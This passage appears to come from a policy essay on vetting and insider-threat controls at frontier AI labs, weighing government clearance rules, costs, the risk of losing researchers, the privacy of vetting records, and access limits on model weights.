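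*NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Reuters story, reports that the NSA is considering rules for AI research on cryptography that could require security clearances and let the agency see the findings first. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused such research. A clearance rule would probably exclude most foreign cryptographers at these companies, while their colleagues abroad could continue working on the same mathematics.

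Gekker and colleagues also suggest a compromise in which the government does parts of a clearance investigation, such as checking for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. This would suit Lin and Jun much better than a formal clearance, and NSPM-11 already allows agencies to offer such help. If an employee is a citizen of an allied country, the US government could also ask that country's government for information. It could not realistically ask Beijing about Jun, so his check would rely on what American agencies already knew.

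### Who should decide and who should pay

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, November 2026) argued that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A 2025 article in War on the Rocks compared labs working towards advanced AI to private nuclear facilities and bioweapons labs. Khawam and Schnabel leave more to the companies, although they too want the government to publish a vetting framework.

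Feldman and colleagues have the stronger case on incentives. As Nevo points out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a lab bears only part of the harm if a foreign government steals its model, and it loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. The same pressure applies to vetting. A researcher may not wait a month for one lab to check her relatives if another will let her start right away. A minimum standard for all frontier labs would remove much of the disadvantage of vetting carefully.

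The government could take responsibility for vetting while leaving hiring to the labs. It could require every frontier lab to vet the people who can copy weights, and it could check the results and supply the labs with intelligence. If officials decided each case, they would have a strong reason to refuse anyone they had doubts about, because they would be blamed for admitting a spy but not for a research project that failed without the right person.

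Money is a smaller problem for the largest labs. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that some companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000 for counterintelligence work, and that Anthropic had hired 33 people for such jobs in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025. If all 33 earned that much, they would cost $16.5 million a year, which a frontier lab can afford but a small company that tests its models probably cannot.

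Losing researchers could do more harm. Just Security reports that China recruits through programmes such as Qiming, which has also approached leading researchers with no ties to the country. Gekker and colleagues warn that overly strict personnel security can slow research and make a lab less attractive to top talent. An engineer who expects to spend years under suspicion has a reason to accept an offer from Beijing, or from a lab in London or Toronto.

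Vetting also creates sensitive records. A lab that vetted employees on all 13 SEAD-4 subjects would collect information about their sex lives as well as their debts and families. A foreign intelligence service would value these records because they could help it choose whom to bribe or threaten. Labs should collect only information relevant to the job, keep it away from ordinary managers and delete it when the law allows.

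### What vetting would miss

A spy can pass all three grades of vetting. A foreign intelligence service can choose someone with no debts and no obvious links to it, or recruit an employee after the lab has finished its checks. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes spied for years inside American agencies that vetted their staff far more thoroughly than a private company can. Vetting is more likely to find an employee under financial or family pressure than a trained agent with a cover story.

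Access limits still work when vetting has failed. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers interviewed after Alfozan's arrest called for tighter controls on what employees can access. If Lin turned out to be a spy, the rule that she cannot copy the weights by herself would protect them better than her answers on a questionnaire.

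Ding's case suggests that a lab's continuing checks would be more useful if they included comparing employees' badge and laptop records. Google hired him in 2019, about three years before he began uploading files and received a job offer from a Chinese start-up, so even a thorough check at hiring would probably have found nothing. A yearly questionnaire would have depended on his honesty, but Google could have compared the records it already held without relying on him to tell the truth.
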